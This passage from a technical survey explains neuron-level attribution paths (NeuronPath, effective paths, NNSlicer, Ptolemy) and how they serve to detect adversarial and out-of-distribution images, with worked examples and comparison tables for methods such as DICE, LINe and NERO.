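- **NeuronMCT** (marginal contribution, Taylor) is the size of gradient times activation.
- **NeuronIntGrad** applies integrated gradients to a layer of neurons, along a straight line from zero to their actual activations. Khakzar and colleagues use 50 steps.

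NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad both give inactive neurons a score of zero, which keeps them off the path. In the a–d example, b and c score 1, and a and d score 0. In the original small network, NeuronIntGrad scores h1 at +1.5 and h2 at −0.5. It selects the neurons with the highest signed scores, so its paths still exclude a neuron like h2, whereas NeuronMCT ignores the sign and can keep it.

Khakzar and colleagues also use these paths to produce heatmaps. A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, but a very small change to the input may switch one, making the gradient unstable. They therefore freeze every neuron outside the path at its actual value. The neurons on the path are all active, so the frozen network stays linear until the input changes enough to switch one of them off. Within that region, the gradient of the frozen network with respect to the pixels, called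 the pathway gradient, is constant.

If we freeze h2 at 1 in the small network, y becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2). This is linear within 0.71 of the input (1, 2), compared with 0.5 for the full network. The pathway gradient is 1 for both x1 and x2, whereas the full network's gradient is 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. The proof shows only that a linear region exists, not how large it is. By the same reasoning, the full network also has a linear region, unless the total input to some neuron is exactly zero.

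Khakzar and colleagues tested the heatmaps in three ways. First, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, and the maps changed, as they should. Second, they removed the pixels that a map ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. Third, they removed the highest-ranked pixels, retrained the network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Lower is better in every column of this table. Grad-CAM is a common method that builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer.

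| Method | Lowest pixels removed, ImageNet | Retrained, CIFAR-10 | Retrained, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.043 | 0.723 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |

Scoring neurons clearly worked better than applying the same formulas to pixels. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is because a neuron responds to a group of related pixels, while removing one pixel from an object has little effect. NeuronIntGrad's 50 steps improved little on NeuronMCT's single gradient, and Grad-CAM did about as well as either without selecting a path. Khakzar and colleagues did not run these tests on learned gates, so the table doesn't show that contribution-based paths are better than paths from gates that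 start at 1.

### NeuronPath in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, extended the search to transformers. Their method, NeuronPath, selects one neuron from the MLP in each block, or 12 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in ViT-B-16. They require one per block because ranking neurons individually tends to pick them from a few layers. The favoured layers were almost reversed between two models with nearly the same structure but different pretraining.

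The method looks for the path with the highest joint attribution score. To compute the score, it raises all the selected neurons' activations together from zero to their actual values in 20 steps. At each step, it sums the gradients of the correct class's probability with respect to the selected neurons. It then averages these sums over the steps and multiplies the average by the sum of the activations. The search moves from the first block to the last, and in each block adds the neuron that gives the highest score together with those already chosen. It never revisits a choice, so it may miss the best path.

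The score resembles integrated gradients but isn't complete, because it multiplies each activation by the sum of the selected neurons' gradients instead of by its own gradient. The small network shows this, although NeuronPath would never select two neurons from the same layer. The gradients for h1 and h2 are zero in the first half of the range and +1 and −1 in the second, so they always cancel. The joint score is (3 + 1) × 0 = 0, yet removing both neurons lowers y from 1 to 0. A high score is therefore useful for guiding the search, but it doesn't measure how much of the output the path accounts for.

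Removing the neurons on a path gives better evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues found a path for each ImageNet validation image, set its neurons to zero and recorded the change in accuracy in percentage points. They compared NeuronPath with choosing the most active neuron in each layer, and with Influence Pattern, an earlier method that multiplies the derivatives between successive neurons on a path.

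| Model | Most active neurons | Influence Pattern | NeuronPath |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

Doubling the activations on the path instead of removing them raised accuracy by 2.0 to 7.3 points. This cannot be used to improve a classifier, because finding the path requires knowing the correct class. The comparison does not include a method such as NeuronIntGrad applied by taking the best neuron from each layer, so it is unclear how much the joint score adds.

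Images of the same class often shared neurons, and classes with similar meanings had similar paths. Wang, Liu and colleagues used the shared neurons to prune the network separately for each class. They kept the neurons that appeared most often across 40 images of the class, set the other MLP neurons to zero, and tested the pruned network on the remaining 10 images. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* reports an accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 9.96% for ViT-Slim, a pruning method that had to train on the same small dataset.

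The 67.7% is hard to interpret, because each test image went through a network pruned for its own class. A network that labeled every image as the class it was pruned for would score 100% on this test. Running images of other classes through the pruned network would show whether it can still tell the classes apart.

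## Effective paths, NNSlicer and Ptolemy, which trace a prediction back to detect adversarial inputs

Learned gates need a separate optimisation for every image, and their objective allows paths through neurons that the original network did not use. Qiu and colleagues avoid both problems by reading the path from the network's activations. Their method works back from the predicted class to the input, keeping only the few sources that supplied most of each neuron's value. They call the result an effective path, an idea they borrowed from compilers, which record the sequences of instructions that a program runs most often. NNSlicer and Ptolemy developed the method further.

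All three can detect adversarial inputs. If an image gets the label "panda" through neurons that rarely contribute to that label for real photographs of pandas, something is probably wrong with the image.

### Keeping the largest sources of each neuron

The procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Put the output neuron of the predicted class on the path.
2. For a neuron on the path, multiply the activation of every neuron that feeds it by the weight of the connection.
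3. Rank the products and keep the fewest that add up to at least a fraction θ of the neuron's value before its nonlinear function. Add these connections, and the neurons they come from, to the path.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every neuron on the path, one layer at a time, back to the input.

The basic rule of relevance propagation also uses these products, a(i) × w(i, j). It gives every neuron a share of the score, whereas an effective path only includes or excludes each neuron.

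In the small network, y has a total input of 1. With θ = 0.5, the products must reach 0.5, and h1 alone supplies 3. The sources of h1 must supply at least half of its value of 3, or 1.5. Since x2 alone supplies 2, x1 isn't needed, and the path runs from x2 through h1 to y.

Integrated gradients gave all the credit to x1 and none to x2, because it also counted the effect of x2 through h2. An effective path never includes that route, because a negative product cannot help reach the threshold. Raising θ to 0.9 adds x1 to the path, but no value of θ up to 1 adds h2.

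Qiu and colleagues found that detection was almost equally good for any θ between 0.5 and 1, and began to get worse at 0.3. Paths at 0.3 were about a tenth the size of those at 1. They chose 0.5 to save storage and time.

### Merging paths into class profiles

An effective path records only whether each connection is on it, so paths are easy to merge. A connection belongs to a class's profile if it is on the path of at least one correctly classified training image of that class. With θ = 0.5, the merged path of the whole training set contains 13.8% of the connections in LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. In four ImageNet classifiers, the figure ranges from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 41.7% for Inception-v4.

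Different classes have different profiles. Qiu and colleagues measured the similarity of two profiles as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. In LeNet, the average similarity between digits was about 0.5. The digit 1, which has an unusual shape, averaged 0.35 with the other digits, while 5 and 8 had the most similar profiles, at 0.6. When Qiu and colleagues merged ResNet-50's ImageNet profiles one class at a time, the merged profile grew quickly for the first 50 classes and slowly after that. They relate this to ImageNet's 1,000 classes falling into roughly 100 basic categories.

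To check a new image, the detector extracts the image's path and computes its overlap with the profile of the predicted class, which is the fraction of the path's connections that appear in that profile. If 190 of 200 connections appear, the overlap is 0.95. The overlap was almost always 1 for normal test digits, which were not used to build the profiles, and mostly lower for adversarial digits.

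One weakness of merging by union is that a connection used by one odd training image counts as much as one used by every image. In the small network, the input (3, 1) has a path from x1 through h1. Together with the path of (1, 2), it covers every connection that can appear on a path when the inputs are positive, so every later input has an overlap of 1. In larger networks, however, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) found in *Ptolemy* that class profiles grow little after about 100 images and never include every neuron.

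Deeper networks need a finer comparison, so the detector computes the overlap separately for each layer. In AlexNet, adversarial images differed most from normal ones in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected layers begin.

The detector also traces a second path, starting from the second most likely class. For an adversarial image, that class is often the true one, so the second path overlaps with the class's profile more than it would for a normal image. The score is a weighted sum of the first path's overlaps minus a weighted sum of the second path's. The detector treats images with low scores as suspicious. Qiu and colleagues learned the weights from 10% of their adversarial images and tested on the rest.

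### How well effective paths detected attacks

This table gives the linear detector's results. An untargeted attack is meant to cause a prediction of any wrong class, while a targeted one is meant to cause a prediction of a particular class.

| Network | Abnormal images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Untargeted attacks | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| AlexNet | Most untargeted attacks | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Most untargeted attacks | 0.88 to 0.89 |
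| ImageNet classifiers | Basic iterative method, untargeted | 0.82 |
| AlexNet | Carlini–Wagner attack, targeted | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | Visible patch at half the image's scale | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | Unrecognisable images | 0.91 |

Targeted attacks were again easier to detect than untargeted ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that forcing a particular label takes larger changes to the image. They attribute the weak result for the iterative method to the second path, which behaves differently under this attack. The second path is informative only if the true class is still ranked second, and an attack can push the true class lower.

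An unrecognisable image looks like noise or an abstract pattern to a person, but a classifier still assigns it to a class. On LeNet, the detector caught 93.85% of randomly generated images. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a network can use effective paths to identify which inputs it can recognise.

Detection did not need most of the path. On AlexNet, results stopped improving once the detector used the last three layers, which are fully connected. Only detecting randomly generated images required a fourth. Checking so few layers takes much less computation, but it also means that the good results are not evidence that the earlier part of the path is correct.

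In 2025, Zhao and colleagues retested effective paths with publicly available code, using five networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across five attacks. The detector did worst on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that rejected 5% of normal images, it caught 80% of the images from one attack there but only 8% from another.

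The retest's results contradict the 2019 results more sharply for unrecognisable images. Zhao and colleagues used fooling images, made by evolutionary search so that a network would classify them with high confidence. The AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.54, no better than guessing. They explain that the path starts from the predicted class, so an image that the network classifies as confidently as a normal one gets a similar path.

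The activation sizes of the same neurons contained the information needed to catch these images. An effective path discards those sizes and keeps only a yes or no for each connection. Zhao and colleagues instead drew 21 random chains from the class profiles, with one neuron per layer, and checked whether the activation sizes along each chain were normal for the class. This raised AUROC on fooling images to at least 0.996, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.80 against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the SVHN ResNet.

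### NNSlicer, which compares each neuron with its average

Zhang and colleagues argue that effective paths are incomplete because they leave out neurons that lower the class score. They also consider the paths imprecise, because a neuron that outputs a large value for every input will be on almost every path, even though it gives no information specific to the input.

NNSlicer addresses both by measuring each neuron against its own average. It first runs the whole training set through the network and records every neuron's mean activation; for a convolutional filter, it averages over positions too. Let Δa(i) be the activation of neuron i on the current input minus this mean. Starting from the output neuron of interest, NNSlicer works backwards and gives each neuron i that feeds a neuron j the local contribution

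C(j) × Δa(j) × w(i, j) × Δa(i)

where C(j) is the contribution already assigned to j. Only the sign of this product counts. If it is positive, the running total C(i) goes up by 1, and if it is negative, C(i) goes down by 1. Zhang and colleagues discard the size because different operations in a network produce products on different scales.

Suppose the mean activations in the small network are 2 for h1, 1 for h2 and 0.5 for y, and that y starts with a contribution of 1. On the input (1, 2), h1 is 1 above its mean, h2 is at its mean, and y is 0.5 above its mean. The local contribution of h1 is 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so h1 scores +1. That of h2 is 1 × 0.5 × (−1) × 0 = 0, so h2 contributes nothing.

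Removal gave h2 a score of −1, because y would be higher without it. NNSlicer does not count this effect, because h2 lowers y by the same amount on an average input. Its scores reflect only how an input differs from the average, so a neuron that contributes the same amount on every input scores zero, even if the prediction depends on it.

A neuron that outputs 0 can also contribute. On the input (3, 1), h2 outputs 0, which is 1 below its mean, and y is 3, which is 2.5 above its mean. The product is 1 × 2.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 2.5, so h2 scores +1, whereas removal gives it 0 on this input. The +1 is reasonable, since y is higher than usual partly because h2 is not lowering it. The rule for ReLUs then stops the trace at h2, so the trace does not show why h2 output 0.

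The factor Δa(j) keeps the signs consistent during the backward trace. If j helped the class because its activation was unusually low, a neuron that lowered j's activation gets a positive contribution, since the product of two negative factors is positive.

Because NNSlicer counts signs, a neuron with ten very weak positive connections can score +10, while a neuron with one decisive connection scores +1. The totals also do not add up to the class score or any other quantity. To reduce the effect of weak connections, NNSlicer drops the smallest local contributions at each step, as long as their combined influence on the neuron's value stays below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues call this threshold θ, the same symbol used in effective paths, but here it sets how much to leave out rather than how much to keep. The neurons and connections with nonzero totals form the slice.

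### NNSlicer's detector and its false alarms

The detector is a decision tree that predicts an image's class from its slice alone. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the slices of 10,000 normal images. If the tree and the network predict different classes for a new image, the detector flags it. Unlike the linear detector for effective paths, the tree needs no adversarial examples for training, which helps because defenders don't know in advance which attack they will face.

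The tests of NNSlicer used a ten-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and 17 attacks, including gradient-based methods, rotations, blurring and single-pixel changes. Each attack started from 500 normal images, and the test set consisted of the successful adversarial images and their originals. Two other detectors used the same kind of decision tree as NNSlicer, but one took effective paths as input and the other took the raw outputs of the convolutional layers.

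| Input to the decision tree | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional outputs | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Effective paths | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| NNSlicer | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Recall is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial. NNSlicer and effective paths both flagged every adversarial image, so their detection results differ only in false alarms.

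NNSlicer's precision of 0.83 depends on half the test images being adversarial. With perfect recall, it means that the detector wrongly flagged about 20% of normal images. For effective paths, the figure is about 49%. If only 1% of incoming images were adversarial, a detector with NNSlicer's error rates would have a precision of about 5%, so about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false.

The results were worst for the attack that changes one pixel, where precision was 0.65 for NNSlicer and 0.50 for effective paths. A precision of 0.50 with perfect recall means the detector flagged every image. One likely reason is that a one-pixel change can only fool the network on images it already classified with low confidence, and the originals of those images look suspicious too.

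The comparison is not quite fair to effective paths. Qiu and colleagues built their detector around layer-by-layer overlaps with the class profile, and this test replaced that with a decision tree on individual connections. The test does show that NNSlicer's scores are a better input for this kind of decision-tree detector.

Two further experiments test whether the slices contain what a class needs. In the first, Zhang and colleagues computed NNSlicer's contributions for some of the CIFAR-10 classes and removed the connections that contributed least. With 55% of the weights removed and no retraining, accuracy on those classes was still around 80%, while pruning by effective paths gave low accuracy. This is better evidence about contributions than the detection results, because a slice could help separate normal from adversarial images without containing the neurons a class depends on.

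In the second experiment, the researchers looked for weights to hide from someone trying to copy the network. They hid half the weights and let the copier retrain the missing ones on up to 50,000 images. Accuracy on the protected classes stayed below 10% when they chose the weights with NNSlicer, but recovered to 90% when they used effective paths.

Other contribution scores can also be used to detect adversarial inputs. Lin and Yu (2023), in *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, compute DeepSHAP scores for the neurons in each layer and reduce them to a bitmap that records only whether each neuron is critical. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, a detector that used the bitmap was about as accurate as one that used the full scores from all layers, and took much less computation to train and run. Discarding the sizes of the scores therefore did little harm here, unlike in the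 results on fooling images.

### Ptolemy, which checks the path during the prediction

A detector is practical only if it can keep up with the classifier. Gan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on effective paths, found that tracing paths in ordinary software added 15.4 times the prediction's own running time on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet-50. Tracing adds little arithmetic, at most about 30% on AlexNet, because fewer than 5% of neurons are on the path. The delay comes from ranking the products, which is hard to do in parallel, and from storing them. Depending on the network, keeping every product takes 9 to 420 times as much memory.

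Ptolemy is a design for a system that makes this check fast enough to run with every prediction. It compares paths with class profiles much as before, but records neurons instead of connections and passes the overlap to a random forest, a classifier that combines 100 decision trees. Users can adjust the method in three ways:

- **Threshold.** Ranking products until they reach a fraction θ of the total requires sorting. Comparing each product with a fixed number does not, and needs only one stored bit per product.
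- **Direction.** Tracing backwards cannot begin until the prediction is complete. Working forwards, the system can select the important neurons of one layer while the network computes the next.
- **Layers.** The system can skip the early layers altogether.

The compiler, which translates the method into instructions for the chip, reorders them so that selection and prediction overlap. It also has the chip recompute the products that a path needs instead of storing them all. The chip gets a small comparison circuit in each arithmetic unit and a separate block for sorting and building paths, which together increase its area by 5.2%. Gan and colleagues got their speed and energy figures from a detailed simulation, not a manufactured chip.

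The table gives the time for a prediction together with its check, as a multiple of the time for the prediction alone.

| Version | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, fraction of total | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Backward, fraction of total in later half only | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The headline figure of 2% extra time is for the fastest version on AlexNet. On ResNet18, which has more layers and more important neurons, the same version more than doubles the time. Working forwards saves time mostly by doing the extra computation during the prediction rather than eliminating it, so it saves much less energy. On AlexNet, the fastest version used 16% more energy than the prediction alone.

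Detection was about as good as with the original effective paths. On AlexNet, the slowest version had an AUROC of 0.94, averaged over five attacks. The backward versions scored up to 0.02 higher than effective paths, and the forward version scored 0.03 lower. On ResNet18, no version was more than 0.01 below effective paths.

The forward version selects the neurons with the largest activations in each layer before the network has predicted any class, so it is not a contribution method in the sense used here. Since a detector can evidently work well with activations alone, good detection results do not by themselves show that a particular explanation of what neurons do is correct.

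The backward trace takes less time if it covers only the last few layers. When Gan and colleagues limited the slowest version to the last three layers of AlexNet, AUROC was almost the same as with all eight, and the prediction and check together took 1.1 times as long as the prediction alone. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding about the last three layers, though both results are for AlexNet.

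### When the attacker knows about the detector

All the detection results so far come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and looks for an image that gets the wrong label and also passes the detector's check. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, treats adaptive tests as a requirement because many detectors that seem reliable against ordinary attacks fail them.

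The fooling images suggest that effective paths are vulnerable. Their makers tried only to get high confidence from the network, not to match a class profile, yet the images passed the check as easily as normal ones. An attacker who aimed for a normal path should be able to do at least as well.

Gan and colleagues tested Ptolemy against an informed attacker. Detection became less accurate as the attack took more of the network's layers into account, but they report that Ptolemy still detected the attack's images. They partly acknowledge the test's limits. Paths change in sudden jumps, which makes them difficult to optimise against, so the attack targeted a smoother substitute instead of the detector's actual score. Gan and colleagues leave better search methods to future work.

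This kind of difficulty has given false reassurance before. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises earlier cases. In 2017, two researchers showed that informed attackers could evade all ten detection methods they examined. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 resisted attack only because they made the attacker's gradients useless, and all seven failed once researchers worked around this. In a later study, researchers broke all 13 defences they examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

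Some detectors do make attacks harder. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) learns what activations normally look like in each layer and which patterns in one layer normally follow from those in the layer before. Ma, Liu and colleagues report detecting over 90% of the images from 11 attacks. In their own test on handwritten digits, a fully informed attacker could still succeed, but the attack needed changes 1.4 times as large and took 1,200 times as long to compute. NIC did less well when Zhao and colleagues retested it against ordinary attacks, with AUROC ranging from 0.53 to 0.96.

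Detectors built on important neurons can be evaded, as happened with AmI, a 2018 system for face recognition. AmI identifies the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, strengthens them and weakens the others, and flags a face if this changes the prediction. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced its detection rate to 0%, even with an attack that used no knowledge of the detector. AmI also flagged 9.9% of normal images, so in this test it flagged normal images more often than adversarial ones.

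Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, partly explain AmI's good original results. With the default settings, AmI detected 19% and 40% of the images from two patch attacks, compared with the 97% and 98% originally reported. Ma and Ye could match the published figures only by changing the setting that controls how much AmI strengthens the important neurons, and the best value differed between attacks. Results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

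Ma and Ye also generated new attack images with the code from the 2019 test. AmI missed three of these at its default setting and caught all three at a lower one. But the lower setting also made it flag 4,948 of the 5,385 inputs (92%) that the face recogniser had classified correctly, so catching the three attacks is weak evidence that AmI can tell attacks from normal inputs. The original evaluation could not have revealed the false alarms, because its test set contained only adversarial images. NNSlicer's evaluation included normal images, so its false alarms can be counted.

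### Adversarial detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not yet found a reliable defence against attackers who know how a detector works. In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked four existing kinds of detector on the CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 image sets. One uses a simple classifier on the network's internal activations, one measures how far those activations are from normal, and two use only the network's outputs. Each detector missed between 97% and 100% of the successful adversarial images.

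The activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, 0.08 on SVHN and 0.37 on STL-10. Values below 0.5 mean that it tended to rate adversarial images as more normal than the normal images. With its threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, it caught none of the adversarial ones.

None of these detectors traces paths, so the results do not show how NNSlicer, Ptolemy or effective paths would perform in the same test. But path methods compute their scores from the same activations that the attacks easily manipulated, so it would be surprising if thresholds and unions alone made them harder to fool.

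Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose a second network, called a verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on attacks against itself. The verifier flags an image if it gives too little probability to the classifier's label. Its AUROC under direct attack was between 0.79 and 0.81, far better than any of the older detectors, but 51% to 57% of successful attacks still got past it. Under a type of attack it had not trained on, with a different limit on how much the image may change, about 95% of successful attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 38% on STL-10.

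The training procedure gives each class a signature, similar to a class profile, made of up to 256 activations that best separate real images of that class from adversarial images aimed at it. It uses these signatures to generate harder training examples. The signatures made the verifier more accurate on normal images but worse at detection. Removing them raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.79 to 0.83, while removing the training on attacks reduced it to 0.01 in the run that tested this. In this system, almost all the protection came from training on attacks and none from the signatures.

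The method in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) detects adversarial images by looking for inconsistencies between layers. In the paper's own test with an informed attacker, the classifier and detector together handled more than 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, at a false alarm rate of 5%. That would be a large improvement on the other figures here, but outside researchers have often overturned such results, so this one needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

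Some recent work has turned to models that handle images and text together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained on one attack also works well against four others, and includes a test with an attacker who knows the detector. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes existing detectors as heuristics that informed attackers routinely bypass, and instead tries to prove that adversarial changes must leave inconsistencies that a detector can find.

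The defences that have held up best are adversarial training and certified defences, neither of which tries to detect adversarial inputs. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label altered images correctly, and certified defences guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, both have serious drawbacks. Adversarial training becomes harder as models grow, lowers accuracy on normal images and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Certified defences take a lot of computation and usually cover only the smallest of the changes that a person would fail to notice.

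## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from neuron contributions

Out-of-distribution inputs are difficult to detect because they can be anything the training data doesn't cover. However, they usually aren't made by an attacker, so a detector doesn't have to withstand someone who knows how it works.

### Why an unfamiliar input can get a confident label

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so a class gets a high probability whenever its logit is well above the others. If three classes have logits of 12, 2 and 2, the first gets a probability of 0.9999. With logits of 6, −4 and −4, it gets the same probability, although the evidence for it is much weaker.

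An unfamiliar input can distort the contributions that add up to a logit, for example by making a few units fire far more strongly than they do on real members of the class. Suppose a unit that responds to whiskers normally outputs 2 and has a weight of 3 for "cat", so it adds 6 to the logit. A patterned fabric that drives the unit to 8 adds 24, even though the image contains no cat.

Alternatively, many units may each add a little noise. If 300 units make independent contributions that each vary by about 0.3, their sum varies by about 5, enough to put the wrong class ahead. In *DICE*, Sun and Li (2021) found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. For images of aeroplanes, the "airplane" logit came from a small subset of units, while photographs of house numbers activated many other units, whose contributions were erratic.

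Unusually strong activations and weights with low average contributions both seem to make OOD inputs harder to detect. In a test with an ImageNet classifier, a standard detector accepted 58% of OOD images as in-distribution at the usual threshold. Clipping unusually strong activations, as the earlier method ReAct does, reduced this to 31%. Ignoring weights with low average contributions reduced it to 35%, and doing both reduced it to 27%.

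### The energy score

The detector in that test was the energy score, which many later methods also use. It combines all the logits f(c) into one number:

S = log Σ exp(f(c))

The sum runs over all classes, and a low S suggests that an input is out-of-distribution. The energy is −S, so unfamiliar inputs have high energy. If one logit is far above the rest, S is almost equal to it. In the example with three classes, S is 12 for the first set of logits and 6 for the second, although the probabilities are identical.

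Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) explain the difference in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* by showing that the logarithm of the highest probability equals the highest logit minus S. Both terms tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number got top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

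They argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data, which makes energy a sensible measure of familiarity. Training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the training loss. The experiments are more persuasive. On a CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD datasets, replacing the highest probability with the energy score reduced average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

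Training on unfamiliar images helped much more. When the researchers fine-tuned the network to give high energy to a large collection of other photographs, FPR95 fell to 3%. The methods below don't change the network's weights, so they have to make better use of what it already computes.

Energy is still a standard part of new detectors. *TriScore* (2026) first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes get larger logits than others on all normal inputs, which makes the energy score less precise. It then combines the result with two other signals.

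### DICE, which keeps the weights with large average contributions

DICE computes the energy score from only part of the last layer:

1. For every unit i and class c, average the contribution w(i, c) × a(i) over the training data.
2. Keep the weights with the k largest averages in the whole layer and set the rest to zero.
3. Compute new logits from the remaining weights and the original biases, and take their energy score.

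The original weights still determine the label, so accuracy on normal inputs does not change. This table compares DICE with the plain energy score and with ReAct. The CIFAR figures are averages over six OOD datasets, and the ImageNet figures over four.

| Network trained on | Energy | ReAct | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 26.6% | 26.5% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
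| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 68.5% | 62.3% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| ImageNet, FPR95 | 58.4% | 31.4% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet, AUROC | 0.862 | 0.930 | 0.908 |

Sun and Li also found that it matters how DICE chooses which weights to remove. On ImageNet, with 70% of the weights removed each time, FPR95 was 35% for DICE, 53% when they removed the smallest weights, and 76% when they removed weights at random. It was 58% with all the weights kept, so removing the smallest weights helped only a little, and removing weights at random made detection worse.

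Their theoretical explanation is that removing units removes the variance those units contribute. Cutting the 300 noisy units in the earlier example to 100 reduces the variation in their sum from about 5 to 3. On CIFAR-100, removing weights also widened the average gap between the highest logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, from 6.7 to between 7.3 and 8.0. A narrower gap could have cancelled out the benefit of lower variance.

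DICE works partly by ignoring evidence against a class. On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement came from removing the 10% of weights with the lowest average contributions, which in practice are the most negative ones. Keeping the most negative contributions along with the most positive ones gave an FPR95 of 60%, compared with 50% for DICE.

The small network shows the risk if we treat the total input to y, h1 − h2 − 1, as the logit and the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) as the training data. The average contributions are +3.5 for h1 and −0.5 for h2, so DICE with k = 1 keeps only h1. For the unusual input (0, 5), h1 and h2 are both 5.

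| Input | Full logit | DICE logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 5) | −1 | 4 |

Of the three, (0, 5) looks the most suspicious under the full logit but the most normal under DICE. DICE is therefore weak at detecting unfamiliar inputs that trigger a class's usual evidence along with strong evidence against it.

### LINe, which selects neurons by Shapley value and clips them

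*LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) combines neuron selection similar to DICE's with activation clipping similar to ReAct's. It estimates each neuron's Shapley value for every class from training data. For a new input, it keeps the neurons that matter for the predicted class and masks the others. It also caps activations, so that a unit like the whisker detector cannot add much more than usual. Ahn and colleagues report that LINe outperformed the best earlier post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

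A logit is linear in the last hidden layer's activations, so a neuron's Shapley value for that logit, with a baseline of zero, is its weight times its activation. DICE averages this same quantity, so LINe differs from DICE mainly in selecting neurons separately for each class and clipping their activations.

Selecting the important features for each class may not even require training data. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) selects them from the last layer's weights alone, and reports better results than LINe on standard benchmarks with several networks. Part of that advantage may come from the method's other component, which adjusts the logits and also improved LINe when the two were combined.

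### NERO, which compares patterns of relevance

DICE and LINe end with one score for how much evidence the network found. NERO checks whether the evidence has the usual pattern. Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, use the basic rule of relevance propagation to score the neurons in the last hidden layer. The relevance starts from the network's predictions ŷ(c) for all the classes c, not just one, and the bias gets a relevance of its own, r(β). The detector then works as follows:

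1. Compute the relevance of every neuron on the training images, and use principal component analysis to reduce these scores to the directions in which they vary most.
2. Average the reduced scores for each class. These averages are class profiles.
3. For a new image, find the distance D to the nearest profile and compute D + λ × |r(β)|. The constant λ puts the two terms on the same scale.
4. Multiply the result by the total normalised activation of the least relevant neurons. A high score marks the image as suspicious.

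The bias term can help only if ŷ(c) is not the logit. If it were, it would cancel the total input that the rule divides by, and r(β) would be the same for every image. If ŷ(c) is a probability and one class has a probability near 1, r(β) is roughly the bias's share of that class's logit. A bias of 0.5 makes up 5% of a logit of 10 but 25% of a logit of 2, so r(β) is larger when the neurons supply little evidence. When one class dominates in this way, r(β) measures something similar to the energy score.

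Chhetri and colleagues tested NERO on two image collections from inside the digestive tract. In Kvasir-v2, three healthy landmarks were the normal classes and five other classes, described as abnormalities, were OOD. GastroVision had 11 normal classes, and its pathological and therapeutic findings were OOD. This table compares NERO with the energy score and with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations are from the class averages. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

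| Images and network | Energy | Mahalanobis | NERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2, ResNet-18 | 0.889, 52% | 0.841, 54% | 0.908, 29% |
| Kvasir-v2, DeiT | 0.858, 44% | 0.945, 22% | 0.927, 19% |
| GastroVision, ResNet-18 | 0.703, 80% | 0.659, 90% | 0.760, 74% |
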